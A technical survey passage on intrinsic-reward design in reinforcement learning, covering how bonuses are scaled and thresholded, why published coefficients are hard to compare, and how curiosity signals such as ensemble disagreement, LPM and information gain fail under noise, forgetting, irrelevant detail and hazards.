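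Larger systems usually rescale rewards automatically. Furutanpey and Dustdar compare their agent with three others that divide their intrinsic rewards by a running standard deviation. Joseph and colleagues also subtract a running mean from each reward, then rescale the sum of future rewards. VIME, which rewards changes in beliefs about network weights, divides each KL value by a summary of recent ones.

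Dividing a bonus by the standard deviation of recent bonuses can stop it from fading. Suppose an agent's bonuses alternate between 2 and 4 early in training and between 0.02 and 0.04 later, because it has learned most of what it can. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01, so the rescaled bonuses are 2 and 4 in both periods. Caron and colleagues wanted a bonus that disappears once the agent understands its surroundings, and this division would prevent that. Fixing the divisor early in training lets the bonus fade.

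Subtracting the mean turns every below-average reward negative. This is harmless when all plans have the same length, such as the 15 imagined steps that Joseph and colleagues use. But an agent that can end an episode early may do so to avoid the negative rewards.

Many systems also cap the reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar multiply their reward by 50 and cap it at 2. Without the cap, an action that the agent has never tried in its current situation would get 11.7. With it, the novelty reward stays at 2 until the agent has tried the action nine times, so a new action gets the same novelty reward as one the agent has tried eight times.

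### Why published coefficients don't compare

When an agent also has a task reward, a coefficient sets the weight of the bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) collects published values of this coefficient for two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD rewards an increase in RND's novelty score, but only the first time the agent sees an observation in an episode.

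| Bonus | Environment | Coefficient | Divided by a running standard deviation first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3B | MiniHack | 1 | Yes |
| E3B | VizDoom | 0.000003 | No |
| E3B | Habitat | 0.1 | Not stated |
| NovelD | MiniGrid | 0.1 | No |
| NovelD | NetHack | 100 | No |
| Both, in the 2026 study | Three memory tasks | 0.03 | Yes |

The coefficients alone don't show whether the bonus was stronger in NetHack or VizDoom, even though the largest is about 33 million times the smallest. If a raw bonus is divided by its standard deviation, its coefficient must be multiplied by that standard deviation to keep the bonus equally strong. If the raw bonus in VizDoom had a standard deviation of 10,000, the coefficient of 0.000003 would be equivalent to 0.03 in the last row. If the standard deviation were 1, the bonus would be 10,000 times weaker. The bonus's relative strength also depends on the size of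 the task reward, which differs between environments.

Two rescaled bonuses with the same coefficient can still differ in strength, because dividing by the standard deviation fixes the spread of a bonus but not its average. In one task used by Malegaonkar and colleagues, an agent has to find an invisible path to a goal that gives a reward of 1. Episodes last at most 128 steps, and the agent receives a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. With both coefficients at 0.03, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times this penalty per step, and NovelD's only 0.3 times. Over a full episode, the bonuses would add up to 2.6 and 0.3, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

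Without a bonus, the agent learned to avoid the penalty by staying put and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Either bonus got it exploring, so the bonus didn't have to exceed the penalty. In another version, where the task itself gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the success rate for four of the five networks with memory, while NovelD interfered much less. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to E3B giving a bonus at every step. Judging by the totals, E3B may also have been too large relative to the reward for reaching the goal.

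They chose a coefficient of 0.03 for E3B after trying 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 on the path task. Raising it from 0.003 to 0.03 increased the success rate of two memory networks, from 30 to 47.5 per cent for RetNet and from 22.5 to 29.2 per cent for GatedDeltaNet. The rate for a third, GRU, fell from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent, so the best coefficient depends on the network as well as the bonus. They also tried 0.1 on the two networks that responded most to the bonus, and performance collapsed. This check used one run per network and stopped after 5 million steps. A coefficient of 0.1 is probably too high, but the best value could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. They also used 0.03 for NovelD and the other two tasks, without a separate sweep.

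Reporting a coefficient is more useful when the paper also gives the standard deviation of the raw bonus and the average total bonus per episode. Another designer could then reproduce the bonus's strength in a different environment.

### Two thresholds for noise

A designer can also build a scale into the reward itself, to separate differences that matter from noise. Two rewards published in 2026 do this with the same function, ln(1 + x), where x is a variance divided by a threshold:

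| Variance ÷ threshold | ln(1 + x) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 |

Neither reward has a sharp cutoff, because the function is almost proportional to the variance below the threshold and grows by at most 2.3 for each tenfold increase in variance above it.

CIG rewards ensemble disagreement that earlier steps of a plan don't already cover. Here the variance is the disagreement and the threshold is the noise term. For the first step of a plan, the function gives the amount by which the reward exceeds its minimum. A disagreement one hundredth the size of the noise term adds almost nothing, so the agent concentrates on places where its models disagree by more than they usually err.

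This threshold adjusts itself because Joseph and colleagues estimate the noise from the ensemble's recent errors, using a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.01. The threshold starts high, because early errors are large, and falls as the models improve. If the predictions change units, the threshold rescales with them. It is uncertain whether the threshold helps. In a maze task, they compared two versions of the agent that differed only in the noise term, both without the subtraction for earlier steps. The confidence intervals overlapped throughout training, and by the end the version without the noise term had the higher average.

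Furutanpey and Dustdar apply the function to noise instead, and subtract the result from a reward for novelty:

reward = novelty − 0.5 × ln(1 + excess noise ÷ 0.5)

Excess noise is the estimated noise variance minus half the novelty the agent expects over the next four steps, or zero if that difference is negative. The agent can therefore pass through a noisy area without penalty if the area leads somewhere new.

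The scale of 0.5 is described as the level below which the agent ignores noise, but the formula still penalises small amounts. Because the weight and the scale are both 0.5, they cancel when noise is low, so the penalty roughly equals the excess noise. In a task where the agent catches randomly moving butterflies, the estimated noise variance late in training averaged 0.0023, far below 0.5. The penalty could reach 0.0023, while the novelty reward averaged only 0.006. In practice, the allowance for nearby novelty reduced the penalty to zero in about 70 per cent of training batches.

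The experiments don't show whether 0.5 is a good scale. Caught butterflies don't return, so the noise runs out during an episode, and Furutanpey and Dustdar say that testing whether the agent avoids noise would require an environment where the noise persists. Their ablations remove the allowance for nearby novelty but keep the penalty. The scale is also an absolute number, so doubling the values of the features the agent uses to estimate noise would quadruple the noise variance without changing the threshold.

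### A threshold on surprise itself

A threshold can also turn surprise into a yes-or-no reward. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses one to direct a language model that searches datasets for scientific findings. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result to propose further hypotheses. The reward depends on how the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

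To measure that belief, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true. It asks again with the result of the experiment in the prompt. If the model answers "true" k times out of n beforehand and m times out of n afterwards, its beliefs are two Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability:

- before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)
- after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

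Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior belief from the prior belief. The reward is 1 if the average belief crosses 0.5, from leaning false to leaning true or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

The following examples apply these formulas to hypothetical answers with n = 10:

| "True" answers before | After | Average belief before | After | Bayesian surprise (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
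| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 4.71 | 0 |

One reason to use a threshold is that surprise can be above zero even when the model gives the same answers both times. This happens in the first row because the second distribution contains twice as many answers and is therefore narrower. Surprise also depends on how many questions the system asks. With 100 questions instead of 10 and the same proportions as in the third row, surprise would be about nine times as large.

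A reward of 0 or 1 also has a known scale, which makes the search easier to tune. The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To choose which branch to extend, it adds each branch's average reward to an exploration term that is larger for branches it has rarely tried. The average always lies between 0 and 1, so the same weight on the exploration term can work for many datasets. With raw surprise, the weight would need retuning whenever the typical surprise changed.

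In the last row, the reward is 0 even though the model went from rejecting the hypothesis every time to accepting it nine times out of ten. This serious drawback arises because the second distribution includes the answers from before the experiment and counts them as much as the new ones. A belief that leaned false crosses 0.5 only if k + m is at least n (landing exactly on 0.5 counts as crossing). The more certain the model was beforehand, the more contrary answers it needs to register a surprise. Using only the new answers to decide whether the belief had crossed 0.5 would fix this.

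Near 0.5, the threshold can instead produce false positives. If the model is undecided both before and after an experiment and answers at random, the reward is 1 about 39 per cent of the time with n = 10. Increasing n lowers this only to about 25 per cent, because each average still falls on one side of 0.5 or the other by chance. Requiring a minimum surprise as well as a crossing would remove many of these false positives.

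Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets, using GPT-4o and a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The number of surprising results it found was 5 to 29 per cent higher than with other search methods. In a separate study of more than 500 hypotheses, experts in the relevant fields were also surprised by about two thirds of the results that counted as surprising for the model. The other search methods used the same yes-or-no reward, so the comparison supports the tree search but doesn't show whether the threshold works better than raw surprise.

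## Where each signal rewards unwanted behaviour

An intrinsic reward can be highest for the wrong behaviour, and careful scaling doesn't fix this. An agent that maximises such a reward may watch static indefinitely or keep relearning what it has forgotten. The signals differ in which failures they are prone to, and a fix for one failure may not fix another.

### Noise that never runs out

In 1991, Schmidhuber was already looking for ways to keep curious agents away from noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* credits the television version of this problem to Burda and colleagues in 2018 and distinguishes two forms. In one, the television is already on, so static is part of the scene. In the other, the agent has a remote control and can switch the static on.

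Squared error, absolute error, Shannon surprise and total predictive variance stay high when the agent watches television static, whether the television was already on or the agent switched it on. ICM's features can leave out the static if the television was already on, but probably not if the agent switched it on, just as they are likely to include which face a coin shows after the agent tosses it. Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian surprise fade in both cases once the learner has enough data.

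Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise creates the opposite problem. Furutanpey and Dustdar discuss SMiRL, a method that rewards an agent for being in states it finds familiar. This works when the surroundings keep changing and the agent has to act to keep them stable. In a maze where nothing moves, the agent can get the highest reward by standing still, which researchers call the dark-room problem.

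### Seven rewards with and without a distractor

In 2026 Joseph and colleagues compared CIG, their reward for disagreement that earlier steps of a plan don't cover, with six other rewards: Plan2Explore, ICM, RND, E3B, a product of E3B and Plan2Explore, and APT, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits over many different states. All the agents used the same world model and received no task reward. The researchers ran each reward five times on each of twelve tasks. Five of the tasks included a distractor that produced random observations when the agent took certain actions.

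Three of the noisy tasks were MiniGrid grid worlds, where the agent must find its way through rooms or handle objects in the right order. Only agents trained with CIG or Plan2Explore kept completing them, and those trained with CIG completed more. Success rates fell to almost zero with the other four rewards without an ensemble, and also with the product of E3B and Plan2Explore, although it uses the same ensemble as Plan2Explore.

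Multiplying the ensemble's disagreement by the E3B score may explain why the combined reward still favoured static. Suppose the disagreement is 0.01 for static and 0.05 for an unexplored doorway. E3B rewards whatever differs from the rest of the episode, so its score might be 1 for static and 0.1 for a doorway that resembles earlier ones. The products are then 0.01 and 0.005, so the agent prefers the static.

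The results on continuous control were less uniform. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to learn to walk before it can explore, CIG kept nearly all its coverage when the researchers added noise, while Plan2Explore lost some. RND, APT and E3B barely left the starting area, but they did no better without noise, so the noise can't explain their failure. On a puzzle with buttons, RND kept most of its coverage despite the noise. The product of E3B and Plan2Explore improved with noise and finished ahead of CIG. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

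CIG and Plan2Explore are immune to the distractor only once the ensemble has enough data about the noisy outcomes, although they are described as immune by construction. Plan2Explore's loss in AntMaze fits this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The comparison also favours rewards designed for its set-up. E3B, which came last overall, was designed for long real episodes, but the agent learned from imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Joseph and colleagues also took the settings specific to each older reward from its original paper without further tuning.

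#### Rewarding one unknown several times

The seven tasks without noise show how much it helps to correct Plan2Explore's reward for repeated visits to the same unknown, as CIG does.

The correction helped most where successive steps overlapped. In a MiniGrid task with a chain of rooms, CIG completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. In continuous control, CIG had its widest margin on a task with three cubes, where the robot's arm often moves for many consecutive steps without moving a cube. On an easier task with several household objects, Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage before CIG.

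APT completed about twice as many episodes as CIG in one noise-free maze with blocked doors. Its reward for visiting varied states happened to suit that task, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers added the distractor. On the noise-free puzzle, APT and CIG reached similar coverage, but APT pressed buttons roughly ten times as often, which would be a disadvantage for an agent whose actions use up limited resources.

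### Rewarding a fall in error

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* deals with noise by rewarding improvement. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. At each step:

1. The agent acts and measures the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
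2. The error model estimates the same quantity for the previous version of the dynamics model.
3. The intrinsic reward is the estimate minus the measurement.

Suppose the model's error when the agent opens a door falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after an update. The reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = 0.69. On static, the error might be 1 before and after the update, so the reward is 0.

Because of the logarithm, changing a sensor's units doesn't change the reward. But reducing the error from 0.004 to 0.002 also gives a reward of 0.69, even though the model was already almost perfect. Information gain has the same weakness, which is why the agent in the earlier four-action example kept refining a nearly exact estimate.

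Noise still affects individual rewards. If the dynamics model predicts a single number perfectly apart from Gaussian noise, the log of the squared error has a standard deviation of 2.2. The rewards average zero once the error model is accurate, but individual rewards are far larger than typical progress. Averaging the squared error over a 784-pixel image with independent noise cuts the standard deviation to about 0.05, so the method suits images better than single sensors.

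#### The results

The first test used the same kind of handwritten-digit task as the 2019 test of ensemble disagreement. LPM's reward fell to zero for both predictable and random digits after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts predicted noise from squared error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and temporarily gave more reward for the random digits. EDT, which rewards distance from earlier observations, continued to give more reward for the random digits.

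In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable positions, the agent with LPM visited an average of 1,434 over ten runs when one wall displayed static, and 1,340 when its own idle action produced random images. Both averages were the highest among the methods compared. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* states in its text that LPM also led without noise, but in its reported results EDT did best there, with 1,276 positions. LPM's reported average over all three conditions implies that it visited about 1,269 without noise.

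The cost is clearer on Mountain Car, the task with a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of position and speed combinations that agents reached, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Falling error (LPM) | 76.5 | **67.0** |
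| Ensemble disagreement | **91.2** | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error in inverse-model features (ICM) | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was present, but without noise it covered 15 percentage points less than ensemble disagreement. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its coverage varied by about 15 points between runs. ICM's collapse is expected when the agent triggers the noise itself.

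On three Atari games, each run with and without noise, LPM had the highest score in four of the six settings. In Space Invaders, adding noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9 per cent, while the score of EME, the best method without noise, fell to zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

LPM needs a second network, though it trains fewer networks than an ensemble does. It also gives no reward until its queue of recent errors is full. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but its proof shows only that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain. A small reward therefore means little information gain, but the bound also allows a large reward when little information is gained.

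### Variation that carries no evidence

An agent can prefer a varied experience even when it knows exactly how the variation arises. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent makes one permanent choice:

- **Inspect** reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off.
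- **Play** leaves that question unanswered but keeps the display on. At each display step, the agent's button sets a digit and a fair coin sets a colour.

The agent can check the alarm at every second step in either mode. Before startup, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first check, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues say that one way of acting dominates another when its record can be used to imitate the other's in every possible world, but not the reverse. By this strict standard, inspecting is better than playing. An agent that inspected can imitate the record of one that played by tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm readings. An agent that played can't work out the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

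The table gives the average Shannon surprise and information gain, both in bits. The discounted total multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay.

| Moment | Shannon surprise, inspect | Shannon surprise, play | Information gain, inspect | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each later display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm check | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
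| Second alarm check | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Discounted total | 2.68 | **8.01** | **1.68** | 1.27 |
| Undiscounted total | 3 | Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

The coin makes the display yield one bit of Shannon surprise at every step, so an agent rewarded for Shannon surprise plays. Viteri and colleagues prove this for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't help. They prove the same for a reward equivalent to squared prediction error. A bonus for rarely seen observations also leads the agent to play if it counts at least 64 steps.

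An agent rewarded for information gain gets no reward from the display and inspects at every discount factor below 1. Ensemble disagreement also gives no reward for the display if each member represents one possible ringing time, because all members assign the same probabilities to the colours.

#### Why patience can remove the preference

Without discounting, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits of information. The agent that plays learns more slowly, but its average uncertainty also falls to zero. After ten silent checks, it assigns a probability of only about 0.1 per cent to a later alarm. If the alarm is due at the twentieth check, the agent is wrongly almost certain that none will come. Information gain averages over the possible delays, so these improbable cases barely affect it, whereas domination requires the agent to do well in every case.

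A discount factor or a fixed time limit breaks the tie in favour of inspection, because inspection provides the information sooner. The tie also can't arise when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero probability. For that case, Viteri and colleagues prove that if one way of acting dominates another, its total information gain is always higher.

Their results apply to agents that have already found the behaviour with the highest reward. A real agent might not find it, and could behave better or worse as a result.

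### When three bits earn more than four

Rewards that measure a change of belief can also fail by giving more reward when the agent learns in smaller steps. The same paper describes a machine with four hidden bits, which gives sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can either learn all four bits at once, or learn the first three one at a time and never learn the fourth.

| Reward without discounting | All four at once | Three, one at a time |
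|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | **4** | 3 |
| Squared movement of belief | **0.94** | 0.44 |
| Absolute movement of belief | 1.875 | **3** |
| Disagreement, one output per possible reading | 0.94 | **1.5** |
| Disagreement, one output per bit | **1** | 0.75 |

The first three rows come from Viteri and colleagues. The disagreement rows apply the variance formula to an ideal ensemble with one member for each world that is still possible.

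Absolute movement is the sum of the absolute changes in each world's probability. When the agent learns the first bit, eight worlds drop from a probability of 1/16 to 0 and eight rise to 1/8, for a total of 1. Each later bit also gives 1. When the agent learns everything at once, fifteen worlds drop to 0 and one rises to 1, which gives 1.875. No single update can give more than 2, so splitting the same information into parts increases the reward. An agent with this reward prefers the three bits to learning everything at once at any discount factor above about 0.56. In the alarm example, the same reward led the agent to inspect, so passing that test doesn't show that a reward is safe.

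Information gain can't grow this way because it is the expected fall in entropy. The entropy starts at 4 bits and falls to 3, then 2, then 1. When the agent adds up these changes, the intermediate values cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final entropy.

Squared movement has the same property for a Bayesian learner. It can't predict the direction of its next change of belief, because if it could, it would already have made that change. Successive changes are therefore uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the whole change. A learner with a fixed step size lacks this property, because while it is moving towards a new value, its next move will probably be in the same direction. This is partly why some agents read the jumping target too often.

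The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because KL(prior || posterior) is infinite whenever an observation rules out a world and so can't distinguish these two options.

The two disagreement rows differ only in how the ensemble represents its predictions. With one output for each of sixteen possible readings, a complete answer counts as a single event, and the total disagreement about it can't exceed 1. Each unknown bit adds to the total separately if the ensemble has one output per bit. A designer who uses disagreement therefore has to check the representation as well as the reward.

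### Forgetting and relearning

An ideal Bayesian learner in the four-bit world can gain at most 4 bits of information in total. A learner that forgets has no such limit, because it can earn reward for relearning what it forgot.

Suppose two constant sensors read 10 and 0, and a poorly designed learner predicts both with one shared number, using a step size α of 0.5. If the agent alternates between the sensors, the estimate settles into a cycle between 6.67 and 3.33. An agent rewarded for weight change then earns 3.33 at every reading, even though neither sensor's output changes. If it stays with one sensor, the reward halves at every reading, so it earns more by continuing to alternate.

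Autostep would stop this cycle. The errors alternate between +6.67 and −6.67, so it would lower the step size and the estimate would settle near 5. The reward would disappear, though both predictions would still be wrong by about 5. The agent could still earn reward by reading one sensor ten times and then the other ten times. Most errors within each stretch would have the same sign, so Autostep could keep the step size high. With α at 0.5, the estimate would move almost the full distance of 10 in each stretch, giving an average reward of about 1 per reading.

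Approximate Bayesian surprise and the variance of the estimate over time are open to the same exploit, because both depend on how far the estimate moves. Ensemble disagreement is less exposed, since members that forget in the same way still agree. Squared error stays high whether or not the learner forgets.

LPM gives some protection because its reward can be negative. If the dynamics model forgets a place, its error on the next visit is higher than the error model predicts, so the agent is penalised before it can be rewarded for relearning. Over a full cycle of forgetting and relearning, the penalties and rewards should cancel. This requires the error model to still predict the low error from before the forgetting, but in the 3D maze its training queue held just 100 recent steps.

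Linke and colleagues gave every target its own learner, so their agents couldn't use this exploit. In a large neural network, many predictions share weights, so training on one part of an environment can worsen predictions about another. The example shows only that such rewards allow the behaviour. Whether an agent finds it depends on how quickly its learner forgets and how far ahead the agent plans.

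### Information the task doesn't need

An observation can be true, new and learnable without being useful. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies active inference agents, whose single objective adds expected information to expected task reward. Each agent's model groups many raw observations into a few underlying states and learns how often each state produces each observation.

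The agent is given everything it needs for the task: the correct grouping, how the states change, and the rewards. It still prefers a worse action if that action leads to many distinct observations. It keeps losing reward at a steady rate as long as the number of possible observations is at least about twice the number of episodes.

As an example, imagine a corridor that shows one of 1,000 equally likely pictures on each visit, and a lever with two equally likely outcomes. The agent starts with a uniform prior over the probabilities in each case. The expected information gain from the next visit is:

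| | First visit | After 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Lever with 2 outcomes | 0.19 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Corridor with 1,000 pictures | 0.42 nats | 0.39 nats |

The second figure for the corridor assumes that the first 100 pictures were all different. If the lever gives a task reward of 0.1 and the agent values a nat as much as a unit of task reward, the agent soon leaves the lever for the corridor. It does learn how often each picture appears, but this won't help it use the lever.

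Unlike with the noisy TV, the information gain here is real, so separating ignorance from noise doesn't solve the problem. Bayesian surprise, ensemble disagreement and LPM can all reward the agent for learning these details. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict what the model predicts. If it only has to predict the underlying state or the task reward, the pictures carry no information about its target. Kandemir and Çelikok reach a similar conclusion and recommend choosing the grouping by how well it predicts value, the total reward the agent can still expect.

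But which information is useless depends on the goals. In their analysis of a single fixed reward, information gain has no advantage over a method that explores only where its estimate of value is uncertain. When an opponent can choose each new goal after looking at the agent's data, the value-based method can fail badly, because its measure of uncertainty is accurate only for goals that don't depend on those data. A suitably rescaled information gain still works, because it measures ignorance about every outcome, whatever the goal.

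### Fading before the agent has found the best action

That rescaling is necessary because an agent rewarded with ordinary information gain can also explore too little. Caron and colleagues wanted a bonus that fades as the agent learns, but Kandemir and Çelikok show that information gain can fade too fast to encourage enough exploration.

Suppose an action's reward has a noise variance of 1. After 100 tries, the agent's estimate of the average reward is typically off by 0.1, but the expected information gain from the next try is 0.005 nats. After 10,000 tries, the figures are 0.01 and 0.00005. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, while the information gain is inversely proportional to the number of tries. If the best action happens to give low rewards at first, the agent may rank it below another, and the information-gain bonus soon becomes too small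 to make the agent try it again.

Kandemir and Çelikok construct a task with four states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/24, a greedy agent permanently stops choosing the best action. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. A larger fixed weight only delays the problem.

They solve this by using the square root of information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run. In the example, the square roots are about 0.07 and 0.007, and shrink at the same rate as the error. They prove that the total loss then grows only as the square root of the number of steps, provided the model groups observations correctly.

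The problem arises when an agent adds information gain to a task reward and always takes the action with the highest sum. It matters less if the agent's only aim is to learn, because then no task reward can outweigh the bonus.

### Attraction to hazards

None of the three signals measures harm. Hazards may even attract an agent more than safe places do, because it has little experience of places that usually end its attempts. Suppose an agent has visited a safe room 1,000 times and a narrow ledge 10 times, and outcomes in both places have a noise variance of 1. Ensemble disagreement is then about 0.001 in the room and 0.1 on the ledge.

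If a fall ends the episode, the agent also loses the intrinsic reward it could have collected afterwards. Early in training, this loss can be enough to keep it away from the ledge. With 90 steps left and a reward of 0.1 for each safe step, the agent loses 9 by falling. Once the room is familiar, those 90 steps are worth only 0.09 in total, less than the 0.1 the agent would get on the ledge. An agent that behaved safely while it was learning may therefore turn to hazards when it has little else to learn. If the designer lets the agent count rewards from later episodes, it loses even less by falling.

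Signals based on belief give some protection against repeated falls. If a fall always has the same result, a sensible learner needs only a few falls to learn it and gains almost nothing from another. An agent rewarded for squared error could keep returning if the outcome is random, for example if the ledge gives way only some of the time.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested several rewards in a grid world where the agent has to cross to a goal and stepping on lava is fatal. LPM and ICM had similar success rates over five runs, and both did much better than the other methods. The success rate doesn't show how many times an agent stepped on lava while learning, which a designer would need to know before using the method on a physical robot.

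A designer can penalise harm in the task reward or block dangerous actions. The penalty has to exceed the largest intrinsic reward, so its size depends on the scale of the signal. Blocking actions works at any scale, but only for hazards the designer anticipated.
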